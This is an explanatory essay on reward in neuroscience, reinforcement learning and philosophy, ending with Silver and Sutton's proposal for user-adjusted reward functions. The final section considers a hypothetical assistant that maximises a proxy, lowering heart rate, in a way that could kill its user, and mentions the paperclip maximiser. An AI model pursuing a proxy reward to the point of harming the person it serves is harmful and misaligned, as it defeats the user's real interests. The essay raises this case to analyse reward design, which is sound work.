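The most serious challenge came a month later in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, by Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), including Namboodiri. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600 seconds. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they licked at the tone, and the second needed about 9. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and about 4 in the second. Since trials were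 ten times rarer in the second group, both groups took a similar total time to learn, between one and a half and two hours. In effect, the first group's extra trials did not speed up learning. Learning about electric shocks followed the same pattern.

A temporal-difference model can reproduce these numbers if the learning rate $\eta$ is ten times as high for the second group, but the standard theory does not predict that increase. Burke and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it.

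The dispute is unresolved. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit findings don't totally rule out ANCCR, and Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but add that many dopamine neurons don't show it. In one region, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest version of the prediction-error theory doesn't predict. The outcome matters less to the question of where reward comes from, because Namboodiri's model also starts from events that are meaningful to the animal without any learning.

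### Reward as a return to balance

Dopamine signals in real animals depend on hunger, as the mouse's reward for cheese did. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016), Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever the rats had just had, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again.

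Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for $r$ that would explain this. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain levels, called set points. Let $h_i$ be the current level of quantity $i$ and $h_i^*$ its set point. The animal's drive is a measure of how far its whole internal state $H$ is from where it should be:

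$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If eating or drinking changes the internal state by $K$, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose that only energy matters, that its set point is 10, and that a bowl of soup adds 2. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the gap between the energy level and its set point.

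| State | Energy before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Slightly hungry | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Full | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The soup is the same each time, but its reward falls from 20 to 4 and then becomes a punishment. Other needs also affect the reward. If the very hungry person is also 6 units short of water, and we ignore the water in the soup, drive falls from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is only 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin choose constants with $n > m > 1$ partly so that an unrelated need makes food less rewarding.

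Under this formula, a person can't gain reward overall by starving and then eating. Starving until their drive reaches 36 gives a total reward of −36, and eating then gives a reward of 36, so the two cancel. If the meal comes one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, its reward is worth only 32.4 and the person is worse off. More generally, Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted total of its deviations from the set points. Without discounting, only the starting and final states would affect the return, so an animal would have no reason to recover today instead of next week.

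The model also covers actions that animals take before anything is wrong. In one experiment, animals got a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, a drop in temperature is a punishment, so the animal learns whatever response prevents it.

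Food takes time to reach the blood, but the first mouthful is pleasant immediately. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates $K$ from taste and smell, and that very tasty food leads to overeating because the estimate is wrong. A slower signal may help to correct the estimate. According to The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026), a study by Zachary Knight and others found a pathway that releases dopamine in the left amygdala, outside the areas usually associated with dopamine signals, in the minute after eating. By then the brain has received signals from the gut, so the animal can connect a flavour with the nutrients that followed it.

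The homeostatic model explains why food, water and warmth are rewarding, which the dopamine recordings did not. It is harder to apply to monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. A theorist could propose a set point for novelty, but no instrument measures a shortage of novelty the way a thermometer measures cold. Adding a set point for every interest an animal shows would only redescribe its behaviour without explaining it.

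### Wanting and liking

In ordinary speech, something rewarding is both attractive and pleasant. The psychologist Kent Berridge argues that separate brain systems produce the attraction, which he calls wanting, and the pleasure, which he calls liking. He studies pleasure in animals, which can't describe it, by watching their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

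Dopamine doesn't seem to produce the pleasure rats get from sugar. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate by themselves and would have starved with food in front of them, yet they licked their lips at sugar as before. *When scientists disrupted dopamine in hungry rats, the animals still showed pleasure* (Moran, 2026) gives a popular account of this finding. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat eagerly, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that the rats' faces showed no more pleasure at the taste and, if anything, more disgust.

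Such results also complicate the prediction-error account. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* cites evidence that losing dopamine affects how well animals perform a task more than whether they learn it. For example, an animal might know where food is but lack the motivation to get it.

Rats with electrodes near dopamine pathways press a bar to stimulate their own reward circuits and, as Schultz and colleagues note, often choose this over food and sex. The temporal-difference rule suggests why it may be so hard to stop. The mouse's error at the cheese shrinks to zero as its prediction improves, but if an electrode forces an error of 1 at every press, no prediction can cancel it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises by 0.5 each time, without limit. Some researchers explain drug addiction in a similar way, though Dudhabhate and Costa stress that the idea remains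 disputed.

A few people have had such electrodes. Around 1970, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted them in a young man known as B-19 to try to change his sexual orientation, which would now be considered plainly unethical. B-19 was given a button to trigger the stimulation. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that the stimulation gave him pleasure. Berridge doubts this because the records mostly describe arousal and an urge to press again. In the 1980s, doctors reported on a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She described the sensation as erotic but mixed with anxiety.

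Both cases fit strong wanting with little liking, but they are old, and neither patient was asked Berridge's question. The evidence from rats is stronger, though it depends on lip-licking being a sign of pleasure.

Reinforcement learning theorists also disagree about how pleasure relates to reward. Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed the question at a conference in 2023. Both treated pleasure and pain as signals of reward that don't always match it, as when an athlete puts up with painful training, but they differed on the exact relationship. The athlete's example alone doesn't show that pain and negative reward can differ, because a reinforcement learner will also accept a negative reward now for a larger positive one later.

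### Too simple to be a goal, or too complex to be inborn

Suppose a woman has spent ten years trying to prove a theorem. We can ask what taught her brain to value working in the library over going to the beach, and what she is ultimately trying to achieve. In a standard reinforcement learning agent, reward answers both questions. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it is hard to find anything in people that could answer both. A signal that teaches from birth has to be simple enough to be inborn, like the taste of sugar. But a person's ultimate goal should be something they could value for its own sake, and few people would say they could value the activity of their taste nerves that way.

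One response, called nativism, is that reward is the inborn signal that food, sex and injury trigger. It fits temporal-difference learning well, because the signal is a stable number that arrives whether or not the person has thought about it. On this view, a twenty-dollar bill has value only because of what it has led to. De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science and love mere means to food, sex and safety. A mathematician would be working on her theorem only because it might eventually bring her such things, which she would deny. He also objects that, if nativism were true, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers the signal. People sometimes behave like that, for instance when they can't stop scrolling through bad news, but they regard it as a problem and can resist it when they reflect.

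The other response is that reward is the achievement of goals, things a person has come to want for their own sake, such as a proof or the happiness of their children. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, among others. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of a set point beyond the body, so that an outcome has value if it brings the person closer to a goal. On this view, the mathematician gets reward from a useful lemma much as a hungry person gets it from soup.

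This agrees better with how she would explain herself, but it leaves open where her goal came from. Nobody is born wanting to prove theorems. If she learned to want it, some standard of success must have guided the learning, and on this view only a goal could supply one. That earlier goal needs an explanation too, and the series can end only in something she didn't learn. The other objection de Font-Reaulx raises is that calories and theorems are too different to play the same role. She tastes sugar immediately and without thinking, but she may need months to find out whether her proof is correct. A defender could answer that small signs of progress provide reward along the way, but would then have to explain what makes them count as progress.

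De Font-Reaulx prefers to solve this by dropping the assumption that one thing does both jobs and treating the inborn signal as evidence about what is worth having.

### Inborn rewards that involve other people

Nativism is more plausible if the list of inborn rewards is longer. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether AI systems could serve people by learning their reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning other values. The word "innate" is necessary because people and animals can also learn values from stimuli whose own value was learned, such as the monkey's light.

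By this definition, food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not in the function, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin also includes progress in learning, which other researchers have proposed as an explanation for play and curiosity. If that is right, the mathematician's work can be rewarding in itself, and nativists no longer have to explain it by the dinners.

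In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the human reward function also contains social drives. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes a friend's happiness rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Another, Approval Reward, comes from the admiration of people one looks up to. Byrnes thinks people can get a weak form of it just by imagining how they look to others, and that this is what pride is. He guesses some people do this 10,000 times a day.

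These rewards need a more complicated mechanism than hunger does, because a thought can trigger them. Someone may realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and only then feel pleased. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the belief that there is one somewhere in the room. If the negative reward came only from seeing the spider, a person could learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He suggests that the brain learns which thoughts resemble the sight of a spider, and that those thoughts then trigger a real negative reward. In the same way, news of a distant friend's illness can hurt even though the friend is out of sight.

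This is a hypothesis about brain circuits, and much of Byrnes's support for it comes from everyday experience. If it is correct, it weakens the objection that nativism turns love into a means to something else, because a parent would get reward directly from the child's happiness. But it also makes the reward function depend on what a person believes, so the function is less simple than nativists usually assume. Part of the puzzle also remains, because a father who wrongly believes that his daughter is safe gets the same reward as one who is right, yet he wants her to actually be safe.

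Butlin himself gives several reasons to doubt that we could learn what people value from a human reward function. If the agent is only the part of the brain that learns and decides, as in Barto's division between the agent and the critic, then brain stimulation could produce a life full of reward. It is also unclear whether pleasure is the reward itself, one kind of reward, or only a signal of reward. And a person may not have a single reward function. Many researchers think the brain learns values through several systems, including one that forms habits and one that plans ahead. If those systems respond to different rewards, the same evening may be rewarding for one and not for another, and the definition doesn't determine which system has the person's real reward function.

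## Whether anything specifies a reward function for human existence

If one brain may learn from several reward functions, its inborn signals don't obviously answer Fridman's question about the reward function of human life. In his answer, near the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Silver started with the universe and worked down to the machines he builds.

### Silver's levels

Fridman suggested that people don't seem to operate according to a single reward. Silver answered that everyday goals, such as picking up an object or influencing someone, are subgoals that people choose because they expect them to lead to something later. He declined to speculate about whether people have one overall goal, such as survival. But he called for a clearly defined problem for understanding intelligence as well as for building it, and said that doing without one is like "an admission of defeat".

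When Fridman pressed him about the meaning of life, Silver warned that he would be "speculating beyond my own expertise" and was doing it for fun. His answer has five levels:

1. The universe follows mechanical laws, but its entropy always increases. Entropy rises when concentrated energy spreads out as heat. Silver said that one can think of maximising entropy as almost a goal of the universe.
2. Evolution may be something the universe "discovered" for dissipating energy as efficiently as possible.
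3. Evolution disperses energy through reproduction, so effective reproduction becomes a goal of its own, and it requires organisms that survive and reproduce well.
4. Brains help organisms to do this. Early brains may have controlled behaviour directly, like pre-programmed machines. Later brains could learn, and some parts of them presumably set goals for the parts that learn.
5. People build machines to achieve their goals. Silver wanted to play Go better than he could by practising, so he built a program that did. Such machines may one day set subgoals for parts of themselves.

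Silver presented these as different but compatible ways to understand the same system. In his view, a brain is both a lot of atoms bouncing around and a decision-maker pursuing a goal. This claim is more modest than a theory of what human life is for, although Fridman praised it as a description of the meaning of life.

### What the physics supports

Silver credited "certain people at MIT" with the view of entropy as a goal, and said he was borrowing some of his metaphors from Max Tegmark, a physicist there. The chapter on goals in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* follows a similar sequence, from dissipation to replication to brains. For the physics, Tegmark draws on Jeremy England, who was then also at MIT.

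Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, but it doesn't have to rise as fast as it can. A stack of firewood would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for decades. Silver's second level therefore needs some further principle that favours fast dissipation.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that a self-replicating system must produce. The idea behind it is that a process is hard to reverse if it releases a lot of heat. For example, if a molecule is 1,000 times as likely to go from one precise arrangement to another as to go back, the change must release $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ units of heat, where a unit is roughly the energy of random jostling at that temperature. For a replicator, the result is

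$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $\Delta s_{\text{tot}}$ is the entropy produced in making one copy, $g$ is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and $\delta$ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. Copying ten times as fast raises the minimum by about 2.3 units.

Replication requires a minimum amount of dissipation, but that doesn't make dissipation the purpose. Driving across France also requires a minimum amount of fuel, but people don't make the trip in order to burn fuel.

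Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the formula doesn't link dissipation to growth and death in the way people usually suppose. Bacteria die and leave waste instead of turning back into sugar and oxygen, and the two processes have different physics. *E. coli* dies at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that number as $\delta$, the formula requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per copy, less than a cell produces by splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. England estimates that the bacterium produces 330 billion units.

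Kolchinsky also proves that a replicator can't both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. In a population of $n$, the minimum entropy produced per copy would be $\ln(g/\delta) + \ln n$, which grows without limit as $n$ grows. But making a copy produces only a finite amount of entropy, so in a large enough population it would fall below this minimum.

England's later idea, dissipative adaptation, is closer to what Silver described. It concerns matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as sunlight or a vibrating plate. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that some arrangements absorb more of this energy than others. The absorbed energy helps them change shape, and once they have lost it as heat, they can't easily change back. Over time, the matter may come to look well suited to its energy source, even though nothing in it is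 alive.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare the chances of two outcomes, A and B, from the same starting point. In simplified notation, their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln P_{\text{rev}} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value for A minus the value for B. $\Omega$ measures how many microscopic arrangements count as an outcome, and $P_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance of the reverse transition. $\Psi$ is the average heat released in reaching the outcome, and $\Phi$ corrects for how much that heat varies. If A releases 5 units more heat than B and everything else is equal, A is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely. But if B also has 1,100 times as many arrangements ($\ln 1{,}100 \approx 7$), B is about $e^{7-5} \approx 7$ times as likely as A.

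Dissipation is one influence among several, and Perunov and colleagues reach their conclusion about it by holding fixed the number of arrangements and the ease of reaching them. The heat in the formula is the heat released on the way to an outcome. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) similarly describes the best-adapted states as those that have absorbed a lot of energy and then released it. Such a state need not keep dissipating as much as possible.

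It is also unclear how far the theory applies to real systems. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* calls the connection "still somewhat controversial", and *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that real systems appear to tend towards intermediate amounts of dissipation. The related idea that systems maximise their entropy production has had some successes, including a calculation that roughly reproduced the temperatures of the Earth's atmosphere. But *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that any such principle must specify whether it means the entropy of the organised system, its energy source, or everything together. Silver's first two levels don't specify this.

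### A reward function for any behaviour

If physicists found that the universe behaves as if it were maximising entropy, that would be weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because it is easy to find a reward function that fits a given pattern of behaviour.

Working out a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a basic problem they called degeneracy. Suppose Maria goes to the library every evening instead of the café. She may get a reward of 1 for being near books, or a reward of 1 for being near her friend Tom, who works there. Either would make her choice optimal. So would a reward of 0 for everything, since all choices would then be equally good.

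A change of circumstances can help. If Tom takes a job at the café, where Maria spends her next evening out will show whether she loves books or Tom's company. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. They found that an observer can sometimes recover the reward function by watching such agents in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

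These methods assume that Maria is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into choices, including all of a person's biases. At least three explanations then fit Maria's evenings:

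| Reward for library | Reward for café | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Library |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Library |
| 0 | 0 | Picks the library whatever the rewards | Library |

According to the second explanation, Maria hates the library and is extremely bad at avoiding it. Moving Tom to the café no longer helps, because if she follows him there, she may love his company, or she may hate it and again pick the worst option. For any explanation that fits, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another that fits equally well in every possible situation.

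Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed explanation needs only a few extra symbols, so it is about as simple as the original. An explanation that gives Maria a reward of 1 for whatever she does is also among the simplest, because it contains little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation would be longer, since it would have to include how strongly each bias affects her.

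People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which can't be learned from observation alone. For example, we usually assume that someone who loses a chess game was trying to win.

The universe can be described as maximizing a reward function that gives 1 to whatever happens next, and it always gets a perfect score. Increasing entropy is a better candidate for its goal, because the second law of thermodynamics rules some events out. But calling entropy increase a goal adds no predictions to those the law already makes. The word "goal" is more useful for something that finds another way when its first way is blocked, as a chess program does when it can't attack on one side of the board and tries the other. Burning firewood would increase entropy, but firewood in a shed doesn't find a way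 to ignite.

Silver's demand for a well-defined problem makes sense for someone building a machine, who has to choose what to test it on. It doesn't follow that people have a well-defined problem to solve. If nobody set them one, there may be no single correct description of what a person's intelligence is for.

### When the levels disagree

Even if each of Silver's levels has a goal, those goals can't all be the reward function of human life, because they would reward different behavior.

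Producing entropy, reproducing and maximizing the brain's own reward would favor different choices. An adult who eats 2,000 calories a day gives off heat at about 100 watts, while an electric heater in an empty room may give off 2,000 watts. Entropy production is power divided by temperature, so at the same room temperature, the heater produces entropy as fast as twenty people. If the goal were to produce entropy, a couple deciding whether to have a child could do much better by leaving a heater on. If the goal were reproduction, the heater would contribute nothing. If the goal were the reward their brains produce, they might reasonably use contraception and not run the heater either.

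People keep their goals even when those goals don't serve a higher-level goal. This counts against the reply that Silver's goals are nested, so that each is only a means to the one above it and doesn't conflict with it. A builder who lays bricks to have a house stops on learning that the house will be made of wood. But people who use contraception still want sex, and no one stops caring about their children on hearing that a heater dissipates more energy. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise reject the assumption that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is "certainly not the case".

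The last level has the same difficulty, because whether a machine serves its builder's goal depends on which goal the builder had. Silver's Go program achieves his goal if he wanted to produce better play than his own, but not if he wanted to become a better player or spend an enjoyable evening at the board.

### Causes and reasons

Even if all the levels agreed, they would explain why people have the motives they do without settling whether people should follow those motives.

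A man may want revenge on a neighbour because his ancestors were safer when others knew they would retaliate. Even if that explains his desire, it gives him no reason to slash the neighbour's tyres. Nor does an evolutionary explanation of parental love make it a mistake to look after a child. A parent gets up at night because the child is crying, and the child's distress is a reason to get up whatever the origin of the parent's concern.

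David Hume pointed out that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of this. Behaviour is a fact about what is, a reward function in their sense describes what ought to happen, and the normative assumptions connect the two. Deriving the purpose of human life from the second law also requires such an assumption, for example that people ought to assist whatever process produced them. Silver doesn't make that claim, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept it.

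Learning what caused a belief can still give us reason to doubt it. The biologist Edward O. Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse argued in 1986 that people evolved to believe falsely that an objective morality binds them, because that belief helped their ancestors. If they are right, we have less reason to trust our moral convictions. But this doesn't make fitness the correct goal, because the claim that we ought to have as many descendants as possible is also a claim about value and needs as much support as any other.

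### Who or what could give life a purpose

Philosophers have long asked what could make a life worth living in this stronger sense. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), Thaddeus Metz surveys recent work and distinguishes the meaning *of* life, which concerns humanity as a whole, from meaning *in* life, which one person can have more of than another. Fridman asked about the meaning of life, but most philosophers now study meaning in life.

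Philosophers largely agree that meaning in life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and differs from happiness. A common test of that difference is the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like. A life inside it could be very happy, but few philosophers think it would be meaningful. Philosophers disagree about where meaning comes from.

**A purpose from God.** In the oldest Western view, God has a plan for the universe, and a person's life has meaning to the extent that they fulfil their part in it. God is then like a designer who knows what the reward function is for, unlike evolution, which has no aims. Supporters argue that only God's purpose could provide moral rules that bind everyone.

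The most influential objection is that Albert Einstein, Nelson Mandela and Pablo Picasso seem to have had meaningful lives even if God doesn't exist. Many religious philosophers now accept this and reply that God makes a greater meaning possible, one that isn't limited to a particular time and place. Metz points out that if pleasing God adds a great deal of meaning, displeasing God should take away a comparable amount.

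There is also an old problem with the idea that God specifies our purpose. If God chose it because it was worthwhile, its worth doesn't come from God's choice. If it is worthwhile only because God chose it, God could have made it worthwhile to count grains of sand.

**Objective values without God.** On this view, nobody specifies the reward function. Some activities, such as caring for the sick, making discoveries or creating art, are worthwhile whether or not anyone wants to do them. Many supporters add that a person must also care about the activity for it to give them meaning. In Susan Wolf's version, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a doctor bored by curing people gets no meaning from doing it, and someone fascinated by a worthless activity gets no meaning from that activity.

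J. L. Mackie objected that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. For example, an instrument can measure a patient's temperature but not whether the patient's recovery is worthwhile. Defenders reply that objective values best explain judgements we are very sure of, such as that curing a disease is more meaningful than trimming one's toenails, even for someone who prefers trimming toenails. This reply is only as strong as those judgements, which arguments like Ruse and Wilson's are meant to weaken. Metz leaves the dispute to the wider debate about the nature of value.

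Tim Mulgan and Philip Goff defend a variant in which the universe itself has a purpose, though not one given by the God of traditional religion. This is the philosophical view closest to Silver's first level, but Mulgan and Goff connect the purpose with value, while entropy is only a direction of change.

**Purposes people set for themselves.** According to subjectivists, each person specifies the purpose of their own life. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. This view explains why meaning motivates people, and it doesn't require mysterious values.

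It also seems to make meaning too easy to get. A person could devote their life to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, and succeed. Richard Taylor discussed the more troubling case of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. Taylor imagined that the gods also gave him a strong desire to roll stones. In reinforcement learning terms, they changed his reward function but not his task. Sisyphus would surely be happier, but many people doubt that his stone-rolling would be any more worthwhile.

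Some subjectivists accept that it would. Others reply that only certain attitudes count, such as desires central to a person's identity, or a judgement that something is worth valuing for its own sake. The second suggestion could exclude the hair-counter, who may not believe that the number matters. But a person who makes that judgement wants it to be correct, and it is difficult to say what would make it correct without appealing to objective values.

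Nihilists hold that nothing specifies a purpose for human life, or that no human life can meet the standard for being meaningful. Albert Camus reached this view because he believed that meaning requires God and that God doesn't exist. David Benatar compares a life with the whole of space and time, in which 75 years on one planet hardly make a difference.

Critics answer that this is the wrong comparison. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if nobody in another galaxy is affected. Benatar replies that he accepts this kind of meaning and denies only that people can have the cosmic kind, which he thinks would be the best. This makes his nihilism easier to defend but less drastic, because the nurse still has a good reason to do the job.

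### Whether a meaningful life has a return

If one of the three positive answers is correct, it would provide a standard for judging lives, but that standard might not be a reward function of the usual kind, which scores each step and adds up the scores.

Two people could each have ten good years and ten bad ones, one with the good years first and the other with them last. If a good year earns a reward of 1 and a bad year 0, both lives total 10. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the life that gets worse has a return of 8.0 and the life that gets better has 4.8. Many philosophers would rank the life that gets better higher, especially if that person learned something from the bad years that made the good ones possible.

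A reward function with memory could handle this by rewarding success more when it grows out of earlier failure. Some philosophers go further and say only a whole life can have meaning, because later events can always change our view of earlier ones. Metz describes someone who takes an axe from a madman, apparently saving lives, but the madman then takes out a machine gun and does more harm than he would have done with the axe. A reward function would have to score taking the axe after the consequences were known.

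For some lives, a reward function would have to count events after death. Vincent van Gogh's paintings became famous only after he died. If their reception made his life more meaningful, as Metz thinks plausible, no reward signal in his brain could have reflected that.

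## Rewards drawn from the world and adjusted by users

A designer could let each user state a goal and then measure progress towards it, without waiting for philosophers to agree on what makes a whole life worthwhile. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) proposes this for agents that learn over months or years, mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measured consequences, and users would correct the choice of what to measure.

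### Tasting the cake

Developers often train language models on experts' judgments. An expert reads a health assistant's advice, for example, and decides whether it is good before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and a reward model trained on such judgments reproduces their mistakes. They argue that prejudgement puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

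Suppose an agent suggests a recipe for chocolate cake with beetroot. If a rater dislikes the idea and gives the recipe a low score, the agent learns to avoid it. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was delicious, the agent learns that the recipe works. Silver and Sutton count the eater's report as a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of following the recipe. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of its experience.

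"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses DeepMind's AlphaProof as its example from mathematics. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent trained to match the expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits. To get from such explanations to modern physics, people had to run experiments and see which ideas failed.

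"Impenetrable" is too strong, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, as when a chess player admires a computer's move. The limit is the best idea a rater can recognise, so the objection is most serious for ideas that look wrong until someone tries them.

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty kinds of signal that could serve as rewards, including cost, profit, exam results, crop yields, energy consumption, "likes", and pleasure and pain. An agent working against global warming might get its reward from carbon dioxide measurements, and an agent looking for a stronger material might get its reward from tensile strength in a simulator. Some of these signals are less grounded than others. A simulator only predicts the strength of a material that nobody has made yet, and a reader can "like" an article without knowing whether it is true.

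### From a user's goal to a mix of signals

An agent that maximised a single signal, such as profit, might become very capable, but users couldn't direct it to do whatever they wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest putting a neural network inside the reward function. The network takes as input the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number, the reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or use exam results if the user asks for help with Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts the network.

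This gives two levels of optimisation. In simplified notation,

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[\,G_w\,] \qquad\qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w}\, U(\pi_w)$$

where $w$ is the set of weights on the signals, $G_w$ is the return when the reward uses those weights, $\pi_w$ is the policy that maximises this return, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with the results. The agent searches for the best policy, and the user's feedback guides the search for the best weights.

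Suppose Anna asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and it can choose among three plans. The numbers in this example are invented. Anna reports "Calm" herself, on a scale that can show a decline.

| Plan | Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Extra sleep (hours) | Extra steps (thousands) | Change in calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard daily runs | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Long evening walks | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
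| Swimming with a friend | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network starts with a weight of 1 on heart rate, 1 on steps and 0 on everything else. The runs score $6 + 5 = 11$, the walks 6 and the swimming 4, so the assistant recommends running. After a month Anna rates it 3 out of 10 and says she is exhausted. The network then puts a weight of 4 on sleep, and the assistant recommends walking. Anna rates that 6 but complains that the constant reminders to go out make her anxious. The network adds a weight of 2 on calm.

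| Month | Weights on heart rate, sleep, steps, calm | Runs | Walks | Swimming | Anna's rating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | **11** | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 1, 0 | 7 | **10** | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 7 | 8 | **12** | 9 |

Anna gave three ratings in three months, while a watch that records her heart rate every minute would take about 43,000 readings a month. The main attraction of the scheme is that a little human feedback can direct a great deal of learning from measurements.

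The scheme has the same structure as the optimal reward problem that Singh and colleagues used to explain evolved rewards. Anna's rating takes the place of fitness, and the weighted signals take the place of the inborn reward function. Silver and Sutton note that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's only overall reward, and the mix of signals as an intrinsic reward that helps to maximise it. But Anna's rating, unlike fitness, is a proxy for whether the assistant is doing her any good.

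### The heart that stops

Hannah Fry, who presents DeepMind's podcast, raised an obvious problem in an episode with Silver that month. An agent rewarded for lowering a person's resting heart rate would get its best score when the heart rate reached zero and the person was dead. She asked how he could be confident that the chosen measurements wouldn't cause problems like this.

Silver answered that human feedback could correct them. If the system's overall goal was to support human wellbeing, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, it would change its mix of measurements when it began to cause distress. He said the paper clip maximiser, for example, would stop making so many paper clips once people became upset. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making such a system safe would require an enormous amount of research.

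His reply works for harm that comes on slowly. Suppose Anna's assistant can adjust a drug that slows the heart. As her resting heart rate falls from 64 to 50, she feels dizzy and says so, and the network reduces the weight on heart rate. This correction depends on Anna noticing the harm and still being able to report it. If one large dose stopped her heart, she couldn't report anything, and a system that subtracted a point for every sign of distress would subtract nothing, just as it would if she were content.

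A designer could rule this out by penalising any heart rate below 40. This is easy for a danger that a podcast presenter can foresee, but the designer would also have to anticipate dangers that nobody has mentioned.

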